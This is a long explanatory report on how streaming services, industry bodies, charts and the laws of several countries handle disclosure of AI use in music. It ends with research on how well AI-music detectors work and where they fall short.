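On August 11, Spotify also asked artists to declare whether they are real people. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*, explains that an AI Persona is a photorealistic, AI-generated identity. Artists could identify themselves as AI Personas from that day, and the badges were due to appear from mid-September. Spotify said it would also look for undeclared personas and let users report suspected ones. Artists who think Spotify has mislabelled them can appeal.

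Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) quotes Spotify's explanation that the badge is "not about how the music was made". Fortune's summary of Carman's story instead described a new way for readers to flag "songs generated with AI". Fenix Flexin and Tyga are real people, so neither would get the badge, no matter how much of their music AI generated. A songwriter who wrote and played every note but released the songs under an invented, realistic face would get one.

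Spotify introduced a new verification badge in April 2026, and profiles that seem mainly to represent AI artists weren't eligible for it at launch. That exclusion probably would have applied to Breaking Rust, the AI cowboy behind "Walk My Walk". PYMNTS reports that he had more than 2 million monthly listeners on Spotify, where he appeared as a verified artist.

Here disclosure does put the artist at a disadvantage, because Spotify leaves AI Personas out of its suggested playlists unless a listener chooses to receive them. An anonymous creator who doesn't declare the persona keeps those recommendations until Spotify or a listener notices.

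### Apple's tags, optional and then required

Apple launched its Transparency Tags on March 4. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* lists four, for the track, the composition, the artwork and the music video. The tags were optional at launch, but record companies and distributors would later have to use them. Until then, the uploader alone decided what to tag, much as with a song's genre, according to Relix's *Apple Music Launches AI Transparency Tags*.

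Apple ended the voluntary period on August 20 with an email to its partners. The new rule requires tags wherever AI "was used to create a material portion of the content", including anything "primarily derived from a generative AI service" (quoted in Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). In the same email, Apple promised to show the tags to listeners as "Made With AI" labels "later this year" (quoted in Mendes, 2026, *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content*). Apple gave no date, and as of early December the labels don't seem to have arrived.

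The technical specification that distributors follow still describes the AI tags as optional, contrary to the email. Alston noticed this on August 22 and assumed that Apple hadn't had time to update the specification. But Apple revised the section on AI in October, and the revised version still calls the tags optional and states, "If omitted, none is assumed" (Apple, 2026). The revision also added a fifth tag, Persona, for invented artists whom people could mistake for real ones.

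The two documents may be consistent. The tags may be called "optional" only because Apple's system has to accept tracks made without AI, which have nothing to tag. On this reading, record companies must declare AI use, but Apple's software can't distinguish a company with nothing to declare from one that ignored the requirement.

Because of the rule about omissions, a missing tag on Apple Music amounts to a statement that AI didn't make a material portion of the track, and the record company or distributor is responsible for that statement. Listeners can't infer anything from a missing credit on Spotify.

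Apple's two music tags correspond to the separate copyrights in the recording and the composition. The Track tag covers a material portion of the sound recording. The Composition tag covers a material portion of the lyrics "or other components of a composition", and melody must be one of those components. Apple's scheme is therefore the broadest of the three and the only one that clearly applies to a writer who generates a tune and gives it to a human singer.

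Apple's specification doesn't explain how much AI-generated content counts as "material", whereas the Copyright Office provides a test and worked examples for its own form. A record company using Apple's specification has to decide whether two lines a chatbot wrote for a second verse are material. Companies will probably reach different answers, and those that want to avoid a label will count only larger contributions as material.

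The Composition tag is also hard to apply accurately, because the record company or distributor fills it in, and the songwriters on many country records work for somebody else. The company would have to ask the publisher, who would have to ask the writers. Luke Bryan has said that he can't vouch for songs by people he barely knows, and the person who fills in his label's delivery form is unlikely to know more than he does.

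Alston's account of the email mentions no penalties. According to Apple's specification, incomplete songwriter credits may delay royalties, and a delivery fails if an artist's international ID number doesn't match the name. The specification contains no similar warning about a missing AI tag.

Apple can do some checking, though. In March, PYMNTS found no verification or enforcement, but by August Apple had a tool for checking the tags, according to *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés* (Belfiore, 2026). Apple must already have had some way of recognising fully generated tracks, since it had announced in April that they made up more than a third of uploads. This doesn't establish how well any such tool can recognise partial use.

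### The record industry's two labels

On July 10, eight organisations proposed labels that every streaming service could share. They included IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, its American counterpart the RIAA, three bodies for independent record companies, the Grammys, and SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and recording artists. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary and defines each label.

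A recording is AI-Generated if generative AI made all or "the primary portion" of its creative elements. The announcement as published by BVMI (2026), the German record industry's trade body, lists three examples: an AI lead vocal, a "key instrumental performance" by AI, and music made entirely from a prompt. A recording is AI-Assisted if people substantially created it but used generative AI for "some expressive elements". For this label, people must have performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments.

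The examples make AI-Generated a much broader label than its name suggests. A single AI performance is enough if it's the lead vocal or a key instrument. Tyga says AI produced the synths and some of the guitar solos on *$tarface*. Synths are a major part of a 1980s-style pop record, so several of his tracks could get the same label as a song someone made by typing one sentence into Suno.

An artist in Tyga's position would much prefer the AI-Assisted label and could argue for it, because the definitions rely on the words "key" and "primary", which nobody has defined. Artists and their record companies choose the label themselves, so they will presumably decide doubtful cases in their own favour.

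Music Business Worldwide describes the designs for the icons, which The Wall Street Journal published. AI-Generated tracks would carry a black tile with "AI" in white capitals, and AI-Assisted tracks a white tile with "ai" in lower case. The icon would sit beside the title, like the "explicit" marker. It would be far more visible than Spotify's credits, but listeners would need to know what each tile means.

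The scheme leaves out lyrics, composition, music videos and cover art "at this point". So a song whose words and tune came from software would carry no label if people performed it. The split between the two copyrights may explain the omission, since none of the eight organisations mainly represents songwriters or publishers.

Much of what Rolling Stone described in March would therefore stay unlabelled. Once a band has remade a demo like Lauren Christy's, the release contains no generated sound, and if the software also wrote her melody, that wouldn't require a label either. The same goes for the demos Michelle Lewis heard about. The soul samples that worried Young Guru would need a label because they're part of the recording. So would any chart record of the kind David Baron suspects, if the AI is audible on it.

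Some of the scheme's backers accept that it's incomplete. IMPALA, the European association of independent labels, calls it an "important initial step", and SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator says transparency is "only the beginning". IFPI and the RIAA expect to give fans more information as the disclosure labels spread.

No major streaming service had announced plans to adopt the industry's two AI labels when Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026) appeared on July 13. Six weeks later, Apple chose a single "Made With AI" label instead. Unless Apple also shows which tag the record company used, listeners may not be able to tell whether AI generated the singer's voice or a lyric in the chorus.

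### Services that detect or ban

Several smaller services identify AI-generated tracks themselves rather than relying on artists to disclose them. Deezer has used its own detector to label fully AI-generated tracks since June 2025. TIDAL announced in June 2026 that it would tag tracks it identified as fully AI-generated and stop them earning royalties, and it later replaced the labels with a ban.

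Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, bans music that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part", according to Briefly, and asks users to report violations. The ban covers more than fully generated tracks, since an AI lead vocal on a human song could well count as a substantial part. An AI-generated demo that was re-recorded would be safe, partly because users could hear nothing to report.

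Reports conflict on how Qobuz, a high-quality audio service, treats AI-generated music. Music Business Worldwide reports that in February Qobuz announced plans to tag AI-generated tracks and remove only those that impersonated artists or manipulated streams. By August 21, Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) listed Qobuz among the services that ban AI-generated music entirely. Qobuz may have tightened its policy in between, or Stereogum may have simplified the policy in its description.

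In August, Beatport, a download store for DJs, announced that it would ban fully AI-generated songs and tag AI-assisted ones, which is the closest any platform comes to the record industry's distinction. According to Stereogum, Amazon Music had not yet taken a position.

Apart from Bandcamp's ban and Beatport's tags, these policies mainly apply to fully generated tracks. They are a response to spam and fraud more than to professionals who use Suno for part of a song, and a hit songwriter could work for years without any of them affecting her.

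### Six songs under three sets of rules

The schemes treat partial AI use very differently. The table applies their published definitions to six songs. People did everything not mentioned in the first column.

| Song | Spotify AI credits (optional) | Apple tags (required) | Industry labels (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI demo, fully re-recorded by people | None | None | None |
| AI-written lyric, sung by a person | Lyricist | Composition | None |
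| AI-made soul sample under a human rap | Probably instrumentalist or vocalist | Track and probably Composition, if the sample is material | AI-Assisted, or AI-Generated if the sample is a key performance |
| One sung word replaced by AI | None | Almost certainly none | Arguably AI-Assisted |
| AI lead vocal | Vocalist | Track | AI-Generated |
| AI mastering only | Probably none | None | None |

The song with an AI lead vocal is the only one that all three schemes clearly cover. AI lead vocals were also among the uses of AI that German listeners minded most.

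The second and fourth rows show the oddest result. Under the industry's labels, a singer can perform an entire lyric written by a chatbot and disclose nothing. But if her producers use software to change one word of her own lyric in the finished recording, as Teddy Swims' producers did, a strict reader could say that AI supplied an expressive element and the track needs the AI-Assisted label. Spotify and Apple ask for disclosure of the chatbot's lyric but not the changed word, which seems more sensible. A whole lyric is a complete role on Spotify and a material portion on Apple Music, while one word is neither.

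The sample is the hardest to classify. A producer might place a generated horn stab under the drums, or loop a generated soul chorus through the whole track. The horn stab is probably too minor to need an Apple tag, and it would make the record AI-Assisted under the industry's labels. The chorus might count as a key performance, which would make the record AI-Generated even though a person wrote and performed every line of the rap. Apple's Composition tag may also apply, because a generated sample contains generated music as well as generated sound.

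The result for the demo holds only if the writers finished the song before they opened Suno, as Patrick Irwin and his co-writers did. If the software wrote the tune, Apple requires the Composition tag even if a band later replaces every sound. Spotify would accept an AI credit for the composer role, since it allows one for any role that AI filled completely. The record industry's disclosure labels still wouldn't apply.

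In a case between those two, the band copies Suno's arrangement part by part, as Kenny Chesney's musicians reportedly did with one instrument. The record contains only human playing, so the industry's definitions don't cover it. Apple's phrase "primarily derived from a generative AI service" might, if the writers contributed little and the band copied a lot. Apple probably meant direct uploads from Suno, but it hasn't explained how broadly it interprets "derived."

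Mastering is the easiest case. Someone could argue that the software has done a mastering engineer's job and should be credited on Spotify, but it hasn't generated any of the music.

"Say La V" belongs in the first row. Joe Nichols' record company wouldn't have to declare anything about it, and without his interview, listeners would not have learned that AI was involved, even under the most complete of the three disclosure systems.

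### Who should do the declaring?

Nobody who responded publicly to the July proposal opposed transparency, but the companies involved tended to assign the work to one another. Suno said it considers transparency important and invests in watermarks and audio fingerprinting, which help software recognise its output. But Hypebot reports that Suno wanted artists, rights holders, distributors and streaming services to decide together how listeners learn about AI, instead of leaving the decision to AI developers alone.

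Suno has a fair point about partial use. It can know that a recording came from its service, but not whether a songwriter released it or played it to a publisher and then deleted it. Someone later in the process has to supply that information. The argument is weaker for a track that goes straight from Suno to a distributor, because Suno knows more about it than the distributor does. Suno also has a commercial reason to be cautious, since some of its customers would rather not have their music labelled.

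The streaming services answered through the Digital Media Association (DIMA), whose members include Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube. Its chief executive, Graham Davies, welcomed better AI data and said it works best when it travels "the entire path from creator to fan". In other words, he expects artists, record labels and distributors to provide it. DIMA didn't say whether its members would display the two labels.

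Apple took the same position in its August email, calling content providers "best positioned to know how their content was created". They do know more than Apple, but Rolling Stone reports that major labels rely on an honour system, which suggests that providers often know only what a producer or songwriter has chosen to tell them. Responsibility for disclosure then falls to producers and songwriters, who have the most to lose by it.

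Services already show this kind of information when they want to. In an opinion piece called "Label The Slop", Music Business Worldwide's founder, Tim Ingham, pointed to the "explicit" marker on Spotify and Apple Music and saw no reason why an AI marker couldn't be just as obvious. He's right about the design, but anyone can check an "explicit" marker by listening to the words, while most people can't hear whether AI wrote or performed a song.

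Mitch Glazier, who runs the RIAA, made the case to artists instead. He told the Wall Street Journal that many fans don't object to AI music if they know whether a human took part, and that artists should stay free to use AI. "Transparency is just the best way to have it both ways," he said. That may work for artists whose fans don't mind AI. Artists whose fans do mind are hurt more by a visible icon than by a line in the credits, and the icon doesn't make anyone more likely to catch a songwriter who says nothing.

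### Charts and awards

Labelling a song as AI-generated can make it ineligible for charts and awards. In an early example from January 2026, Sweden's record industry body kept "Jag vet, du är inte min", a popular song by the act Jacub, off the official chart under a rule that excludes mainly AI-generated songs. The team behind it said that experienced musicians had written the song and used AI as a tool. That defence, which would sound familiar to many of the writers in Nashville, didn't get the song onto the chart.

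ARIA followed in August with a more detailed rule for the Australian charts. Its definitions match the industry's July labels almost word for word, including the examples of an AI lead vocal and a key AI instrumental performance. An artist who voluntarily labels a track AI-Generated is therefore also supplying evidence for keeping it off the chart. Tracks labelled AI-Assisted can stay on.

Billboard had no AI disclosure rule at the end of 2025, according to Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW*. The site wanted Billboard to exclude AI songs, give them their own chart or at least identify them, and suggested disclosure for any song with "50% or more participation via AI". It didn't explain how to measure participation, and people would disagree about whether a song with a human lyric over a generated track meets that threshold. Meanwhile, Suno was advertising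 that its users' songs could end up on the charts.

"Rubberz" reached the Hot 100 the following summer, so AI-generated music could evidently still get in. It's an imperfect test of Billboard's policy, though, because Fenix Flexin was denying at the time that he had used AI, and a ban that depends on what artists report wouldn't have kept the song off the chart.

Under rules the Recording Academy introduced in 2023, only human creators can win Grammys. Their contribution must be more than trivial and relevant to the category. A songwriting entry needs meaningful human work on the music or lyrics, and a performance entry needs a meaningful human performance.

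The Academy backs the industry's labels, but its own rules can produce the opposite result. A songwriter who writes a song and releases it with an AI singer could compete for a songwriting Grammy with a track labelled AI-Generated. If another songwriter had software write both the words and the tune, then hired a vocalist and a live band, the record would need no label, but the song couldn't win a songwriting award. The Academy would first have to find out that software wrote the song, and Harvey Mason Jr. already suspects that some entrants aren't being fully open.

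## Does any law require listeners to be told?

In the European Union and China, the law can require a songwriter or record company to disclose AI in a released track, especially if AI sings the lead vocal. South Korea's law applies to companies that offer AI services, not to musicians who use them. No US law in force seems to require anyone to tell listeners about AI, although lying to them about it can break consumer law. No country legally requires a label on a human-written song just because AI made the demo. Ignoring a platform's disclosure rules or a trade body's labels isn't illegal in itself.

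### The EU's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places one duty on the companies that provide generators and another on "deployers", the people and businesses that use AI professionally. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* counts anyone who regularly earns money from an activity as acting professionally. A songwriter with a publishing deal is therefore a deployer when she uses Suno, but a teenager who makes songs for friends isn't.

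Generator companies must give their output a software-readable mark and provide a way to detect it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to songs and instrumental music, including material that mixes AI and human work. The duty covers a Suno demo even if only one publisher hears it. Noise reduction, compression and equalisation are exempt as standard editing, so most AI mastering probably is too.

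The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how to comply with Article 50. Companies that sign it agree to mark audio files with digitally signed metadata and an inaudible watermark, and to offer a detection tool, normally free. The code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), but companies that don't sign it must still comply with Article 50 in some other way.

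Listeners learn nothing from this unless they check the file. But anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake (a "deployer") must disclose it in a way people can notice. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic work, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 50* limits the duty to disclosure that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work".

Both duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on July 24 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), gave providers of generators already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) extends only the marking deadline, so deployers got no extra time.

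Deployers don't have to label deepfakes they generated before August 2. The best-known disputes of 2026 involve "Rubberz", Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer" and Tyga's *$tarface*, which all came out before then and so wouldn't need labels even if the law covers such songs.

### Can a pop song be a deepfake?

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. A copy of a famous singer's voice clearly fits this definition, but an AI voice that resembles no existing person doesn't seem to.

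The European Commission reads the definition of a deepfake much more broadly. In its guidelines, "existing" includes people who could plausibly exist, "persons" includes their voices and performances, and authenticity covers how something was made, including whether real people took part. An invented singer whom listeners would take for a human therefore probably counts as a deepfake, even if nobody meant to deceive them.

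The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject that reading and take "existing" literally. Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act’s rules on AI content labeling and training* (2026) gives only one musical example of a deepfake, a clone of a real artist's voice. In *How the EU AI Act’s New Transparency Rules Affect Your Music Releases* (2026), the music distributor iMusician takes the broader view and tells artists to disclose any synthetic vocals that people could mistake for real ones.

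An AI backing part is less likely to need disclosure. The closest example in the guidelines is a film of real actors in front of an AI-generated background, which doesn't count as a deepfake. Generated drums or strings behind a human singer seem similar. But the guidelines also warn about "simulated performances including parts thereof", and a long guitar solo is more like a performance than a backdrop. If Tyga had generated his solos in September, it would have been harder to tell whether he had to disclose them than whether a producer had to disclose a quiet organ part.

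The guidelines also don't settle whether listeners must be told when AI changes one word, as Teddy Swims' producers did. They treat small technical edits as harmless, but in their example, an edit to a radio broadcast, the speaker's words stay the same. Changing "love" to "light" in a singer's own voice alters what a real person appears to have sung. A regulator would probably ignore the change, because one word hardly affects how listeners understand the recording.

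The law is easier to apply to lyrics and melodies. Article 50 requires deployers to label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest, which excludes nearly all pop lyrics. If a person sings a tune that Suno generated, the recording contains no AI-generated audio or deepfake, so Article 50 doesn't require a label for the melody either. The record industry's labels have the same gap.

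In June, IMPF, the trade body for independent music publishers, asked for more guidance on music and a sharper distinction between songs made mostly by AI and songs with limited AI help (*Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines*, 2026). It also warned that advertisers could pay for synthetic tracks without realising that nobody owns the copyright. The final guidelines give AI-generated music in the style of existing artists as an example of an artistic deepfake. They don't mention an otherwise human-made song with one AI-generated instrument.

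### Where the label goes, and who adds it

The European Commission's code normally calls for a short spoken disclaimer at the start of an audio-only deepfake. A pop song can follow the lighter rule for artistic works, which allows the label to appear beside the track on a streaming service or on the packaging of a CD.

Under the code, people must be able to see the label without taking extra steps, and the guidelines rule out information hidden under layers of menus. Spotify's AI credits may be inadequate because listeners have to look for them. iMusician suggests that artists can disclose AI use in the metadata they send to a distributor, but that works only if the streaming service displays it.

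The duty belongs to the deployer, meaning whoever decides to use the AI and controls how it is used. That is probably the record company if it approves a generated vocal, or a freelance producer who adds one without telling anybody. Under the guidelines, a streaming service that only distributes other people's music isn't a deployer, although Music Business Worldwide lists streaming services among the possible ones.

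The law also covers deployers outside the EU who expect people in the EU to hear the result, so a Nashville artist who releases a song worldwide has to comply.

Article 50 doesn't limit the disclosure duty to released music, either. A European songwriter who pitches a demo sung in a copy of a star's voice should presumably tell the publisher it's AI. The duty is less clear for a demo with an invented singer, because a publisher who receives Suno demos every day may not expect the singer to be real.

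The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. A self-employed songwriter with a turnover of €100,000 would therefore presumably face at most €3,000. National authorities enforce the rule and anyone can complain to them, but a listener would first have to learn that the voice was AI.

### China makes the uploader declare it

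China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025, and divide labelling duties among three parties. One of them, the company that provides the AI generator, must put a hidden label in the file's metadata. If the output could confuse or mislead the public, the company must also add a label people can notice. For audio, that can be a spoken notice, a rhythmic signal or a visible notice in the app. The accompanying national standard specifies the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

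Anyone who publishes AI-generated content on an online platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. The platform also checks the metadata for a hidden label. If it finds one, it tells users that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the uploader has declared the content, it says the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither, but it detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

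These rules are broader than the EU's because they apply whether or not a voice resembles a real person's, and they have no lighter requirements for art. They also set no minimum amount of AI, so an uploader should probably declare a generated backing part as well as a generated singer.

A generator company may supply a file without the noticeable label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file. The company must then keep a record for at least six months. A professional who gets such a file still can't legally publish it without a declaration. The uploader's duty to make that declaration doesn't apply to a demo sent privately to a publisher, or to a human re-recording of the demo.

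### South Korea regulates the AI company

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 31 requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that a service uses it and to label the output as AI-generated. If the output is sound, images or video that people could easily mistake for reality, the notice must be clear. As in the EU, a business can label artistic work in a way that doesn't spoil it.

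It must inform only its users, and a songwriter who types a prompt into a generator already knows that the result is AI. Government guidance treats a film company that makes a movie with AI tools as a user, with no labelling duty of its own. By the same logic, this law doesn't require a songwriter or record company that releases a generated vocal to tell listeners.

AI companies that break the law can be fined at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Korean songwriters face a stricter rule from their collecting society, KOMCA. Since March 2025, they have had to confirm that AI contributed nothing to a song before they can register it. They make this disclosure to KOMCA, and listeners don't see it.

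### What US law covers instead

California's AI Transparency Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, is the closest U.S. equivalent to Article 50. It covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden information, including the company's name and the time of creation, in images, video and audio, and provide a free detection tool. They must also offer users a visible or audible label, which users can decline.

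Suno is almost certainly big enough for the law to cover, but Treblo, the four-person company whose software apparently made "Rubberz", may not be. Neither company's customers have to tell listeners anything. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users the hidden information, but the law defines these platforms as search engines and social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services, so music streaming services may not qualify.

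Laws on voice replicas deal with permission instead of disclosure. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, lets people sue over unauthorised imitations of their voices. An imitation labelled as AI still needs the singer's consent, while a voice that doesn't imitate anyone doesn't infringe anyone's rights. The Act concerns voices made available to the public, so it probably doesn't cover a private demo that imitates a star's voice and is sent to that star.

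Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers whom viewers could mistake for real people. The law covers only advertisements and exempts audio ads, so a radio commercial with an AI-generated singer needs no disclosure.

### When silence becomes deception

General consumer law could still apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under the test it set out in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

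The law is easiest to apply when a seller makes a false statement. Milli Vanilli's record company sold an album that credited two men who hadn't sung on it, and in 1991 a court approved a settlement that gave buyers partial refunds. *Serova v. Sony Music Entertainment* is closer to the AI disputes. A fan claimed that an impersonator had sung three songs on a posthumous Michael Jackson album whose cover said Jackson had performed the vocals. In 2022 the California Supreme Court ruled that Sony's promotional claims were commercial speech, so consumer law could apply to them even though Sony hadn't witnessed the recording. The parties had settled by then, and no court decided whether the singer was an impostor.

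A record company that credits a human vocalist for a generated performance, or advertises a generated track as "100 percent human", would be in a similar position. Fenix Flexin's denial to an interviewer is a less clear case, because a court would first have to decide whether he was promoting a product or just answering a question.

Saying nothing about AI use is much harder to challenge as deceptive. In a 1984 case about tractors, the FTC distinguished half-truths from pure omissions, where a seller says nothing on a subject and gives no misleading impression. It generally doesn't treat pure omissions as deceptive. A challenger would have to show that listeners reasonably assume an unlabelled song is human-made. In Zhu and Molnar's email experiment, people assumed human authorship by default, which supports this argument. But the assumption becomes less reasonable as listeners hear more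 about AI music.

They would also have to show that knowing about the AI would have mattered to listeners. Surveys in which many people say an AI label would put them off support that claim, though the continued success of "Rubberz" after the admission weakens it. Private lawsuits under state law usually also require a financial loss, and a subscriber who streams one more song pays nothing extra for it.

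EU consumer law applies a similar test, based on whether the seller left out information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* warns that failing to disclose AI use could be a misleading omission, particularly in advertising and influencer marketing. Either law is unlikely to be enforced against a songwriter whose work reaches the public through a record company, because she usually makes no claims to listeners.

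### What a professional songwriter has to do

Whether the law requires listeners to be told depends on where they will hear the music, assuming that a person wrote the song and nobody lies about how it was made.

| Place | AI demo, re-recorded by a band | AI backing part in the release | Invented AI lead singer in the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No need to tell listeners | Probably nothing, unless it's a featured performance | Label it, if the Commission's reading is right |
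| China | Nothing to declare | Probably declare it when uploading | Declare it when uploading |
| South Korea | Nothing | Nothing under the AI Basic Act | Nothing under the AI Basic Act |
| United States | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A songwriter who only supplies the song can usually leave any labelling or declaration to whoever releases it, but in the EU she may share the duty if she generated the vocal herself with AI. She should at least tell the record company, because it can't label the vocal as AI-generated if it believes the singer is human.

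## Can detectors and watermarks replace the honour system?

Most disclosure rules rely on people to report their AI use truthfully. Software that examines the recording could make that unnecessary. It already works well on tracks that come straight from a well-known generator. It is much less reliable when a track mixes human and generated parts, and it can't detect AI use when a band has re-recorded a generated demo.

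### How a detector works

An AI detector is usually a neural network. Its developers train it on recordings they know to be human and others they know to be generated until it can tell them apart. It may learn the wrong difference, though. If the human examples were mostly classical and the generated ones mostly rap, it might just learn to recognise classical music.

To train the detector in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) made every "AI" example from a human-made track. Most music generators compose a song in a compressed code, then use a decoder to turn the code into sound. The researchers compressed 25,000 human-made tracks and ran them back through nine versions of such decoders. Each copy had the same notes, words and singer as the original, so the detector could learn to tell them apart only by what the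 decoder had done to the sound.

The detector sorted 99.8 percent of the test tracks correctly. It also recognised 99.9 percent of 2,500 snippets that a complete generator, MusicGen, had composed from prompts. But people had written and performed every "AI" track in the main test, so the detector was recognising how the sound was produced rather than who wrote the music.

The traces come from the way a decoder expands a short code into thousands of sound samples per second. It does this in fixed steps, which leave regular peaks in the frequency spectrum. Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, give the position of a peak as

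sampling rate / (2 × step size).

At 48,000 samples a second and a step size of 8, the peak is at 3,000 Hz. It stays there for every song because the decoder's designers fixed the step size when they built it. Different generators leave different peaks, so Deezer can often tell which generator made a track.

The method's main weakness is its reliance on traces it has been trained to detect. When Afchar and colleagues trained a detector on one family of decoders and tested it on another, it detected almost none of the AI-generated tracks. It classified them as human-made because it found no familiar traces, so a clean result doesn't prove that people made a recording. Ordinary editing can also lower accuracy. Retraining largely fixed both problems, but the researchers expect new generators and new kinds of editing to keep appearing, and compare the work to updating antivirus software.

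Deezer's team had acknowledged by August 2025 that its tool could detect songs from only certain generators, according to Michigan Public (2025). The company has since said it is getting better at detecting songs from generators it has no examples from.

### Tests on unfamiliar music

In the largest comparison so far, *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on a collection of 361,166 tracks, including output from Suno, Udio and eight other generators. They trained nine of the detectors on part of the collection. Five of those then correctly classified at least 99.5 percent of the remaining tracks as human or AI music, averaging the accuracy for each type.

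Two commercial products did far worse. Ircam, whose Amplify business sells one of them, advertises 99 percent accuracy and a false alarm rate below 1 percent. In this test its detector caught 71 percent of the AI tracks, and the reported results imply that it wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the human ones. The other product, from Resemble AI, wrongly flagged 71 percent of the human tracks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers couldn't train these two products on the collection, but a record company that buys a detector will also use it on music it wasn't trained on.

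Liu and colleagues got more encouraging results on unseen generators than Deezer had earlier. They repeatedly left one generator out of training and then tested the detectors on it. The best detectors often scored above 95 percent, perhaps partly because some of the generators were trained on the same music. Deezer's published method was less consistent and missed many tracks from several of the excluded generators.

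The detectors did worse on unfamiliar human music. The researchers ran them on 8,672 tracks uploaded before 2010, when none of these generators existed, so every flag was a mistake. Deezer's published method did best, flagging 5.6 percent. The next best flagged 20 percent, and four of the five detectors that had scored almost perfectly on familiar material flagged more than 40 percent.

### What 99.8 percent means

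Deezer advertises 99.8 percent accuracy for the detector it uses, which suggests that the detector misclassifies 0.2 percent of tracks. In June 2026 Deezer was receiving about 75,000 AI tracks a day, or 44 percent of its uploads, so about 95,000 were human. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of those human tracks, it would mislabel about 190 a day as AI.

According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), its detection tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At that rate, there would be fewer than ten false alarms a day, or about 3,500 a year. The low rate also makes Deezer's playlist figures more believable. Among people with 500 human-made tracks, 5 percent would have at least one wrongly flagged at a rate of 1 in 10,000, compared with 39 percent at 1 in 1,000.

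False alarms matter more to a record company, because few of its releases are likely to be fully generated. Suppose 100 of a major label's 10,000 releases are. A good detector catches practically all of them. If it also flags 0.2 percent of the 9,900 human releases, that adds about 20 false alarms, and one flag in six is wrong. The table compares this with Deezer's published rate and with the result from *MUSEBENCH*:

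| False-alarm rate | Human tracks flagged daily on Deezer | Share of the label's flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, as Deezer states | Fewer than 10 | 1% |
| 0.2% | 190 | 17% |
| 5.6%, as in *MUSEBENCH* | 5,300 | 85% |

The last row probably understates how well Deezer's own product performs. Liu and colleagues tested the published method, whereas Deezer trained its system on 94 million songs, according to The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026). Still, 5.6 percent is 560 times 0.01 percent, and Deezer sells the detector.

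A major label could check a detector's false-positive rate on its own back catalogue. If the detector flagged none of 30,000 random recordings from before 2010, the label could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate for such music was below 1 in 10,000. The rate might differ for newer records, because modern production uses more software.

A false alarm can harm an artist. Deezer leaves flagged tracks out of its recommendations, and in July it said it would take down AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. An unknown artist whose track the detector wrongly flagged could lose listeners under the first rule and then the track under the second. Deezer tags whole albums to reduce errors, but a mistake then affects every song on the album. Billboard uses the same tool to identify AI-generated tracks in its charts, according to Deezer (2026), so Billboard doesn't depend entirely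 on what artists say.

### Tracks that are only partly generated

Professionals may well use a generator for just one part of a recording. Another Deezer team, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, tested what a standard detector does with such tracks. They took 150 songs with separate vocals and backing, ran one of the two through a decoder and mixed them again at different volumes. The detector could answer only "human" or "fully generated", and this is how often it chose the second:

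| Song | AI part 12 decibels quieter | Normal balance | AI part 12 decibels louder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human vocal, AI backing | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| AI vocal, human backing | 12% | 55% | 89% |

The detector nearly always flags a song in which a person sings every word over a generated backing, just as it would flag a song made from a single prompt. But it misses generated vocals over a real band almost half the time. This is a problem for a labelling system because generated vocals are among the uses listeners mind most. The researchers think the detector misses more vocals because it examines high frequencies, where drums are strong and voices are weaker. Singers also pause more than bands do.

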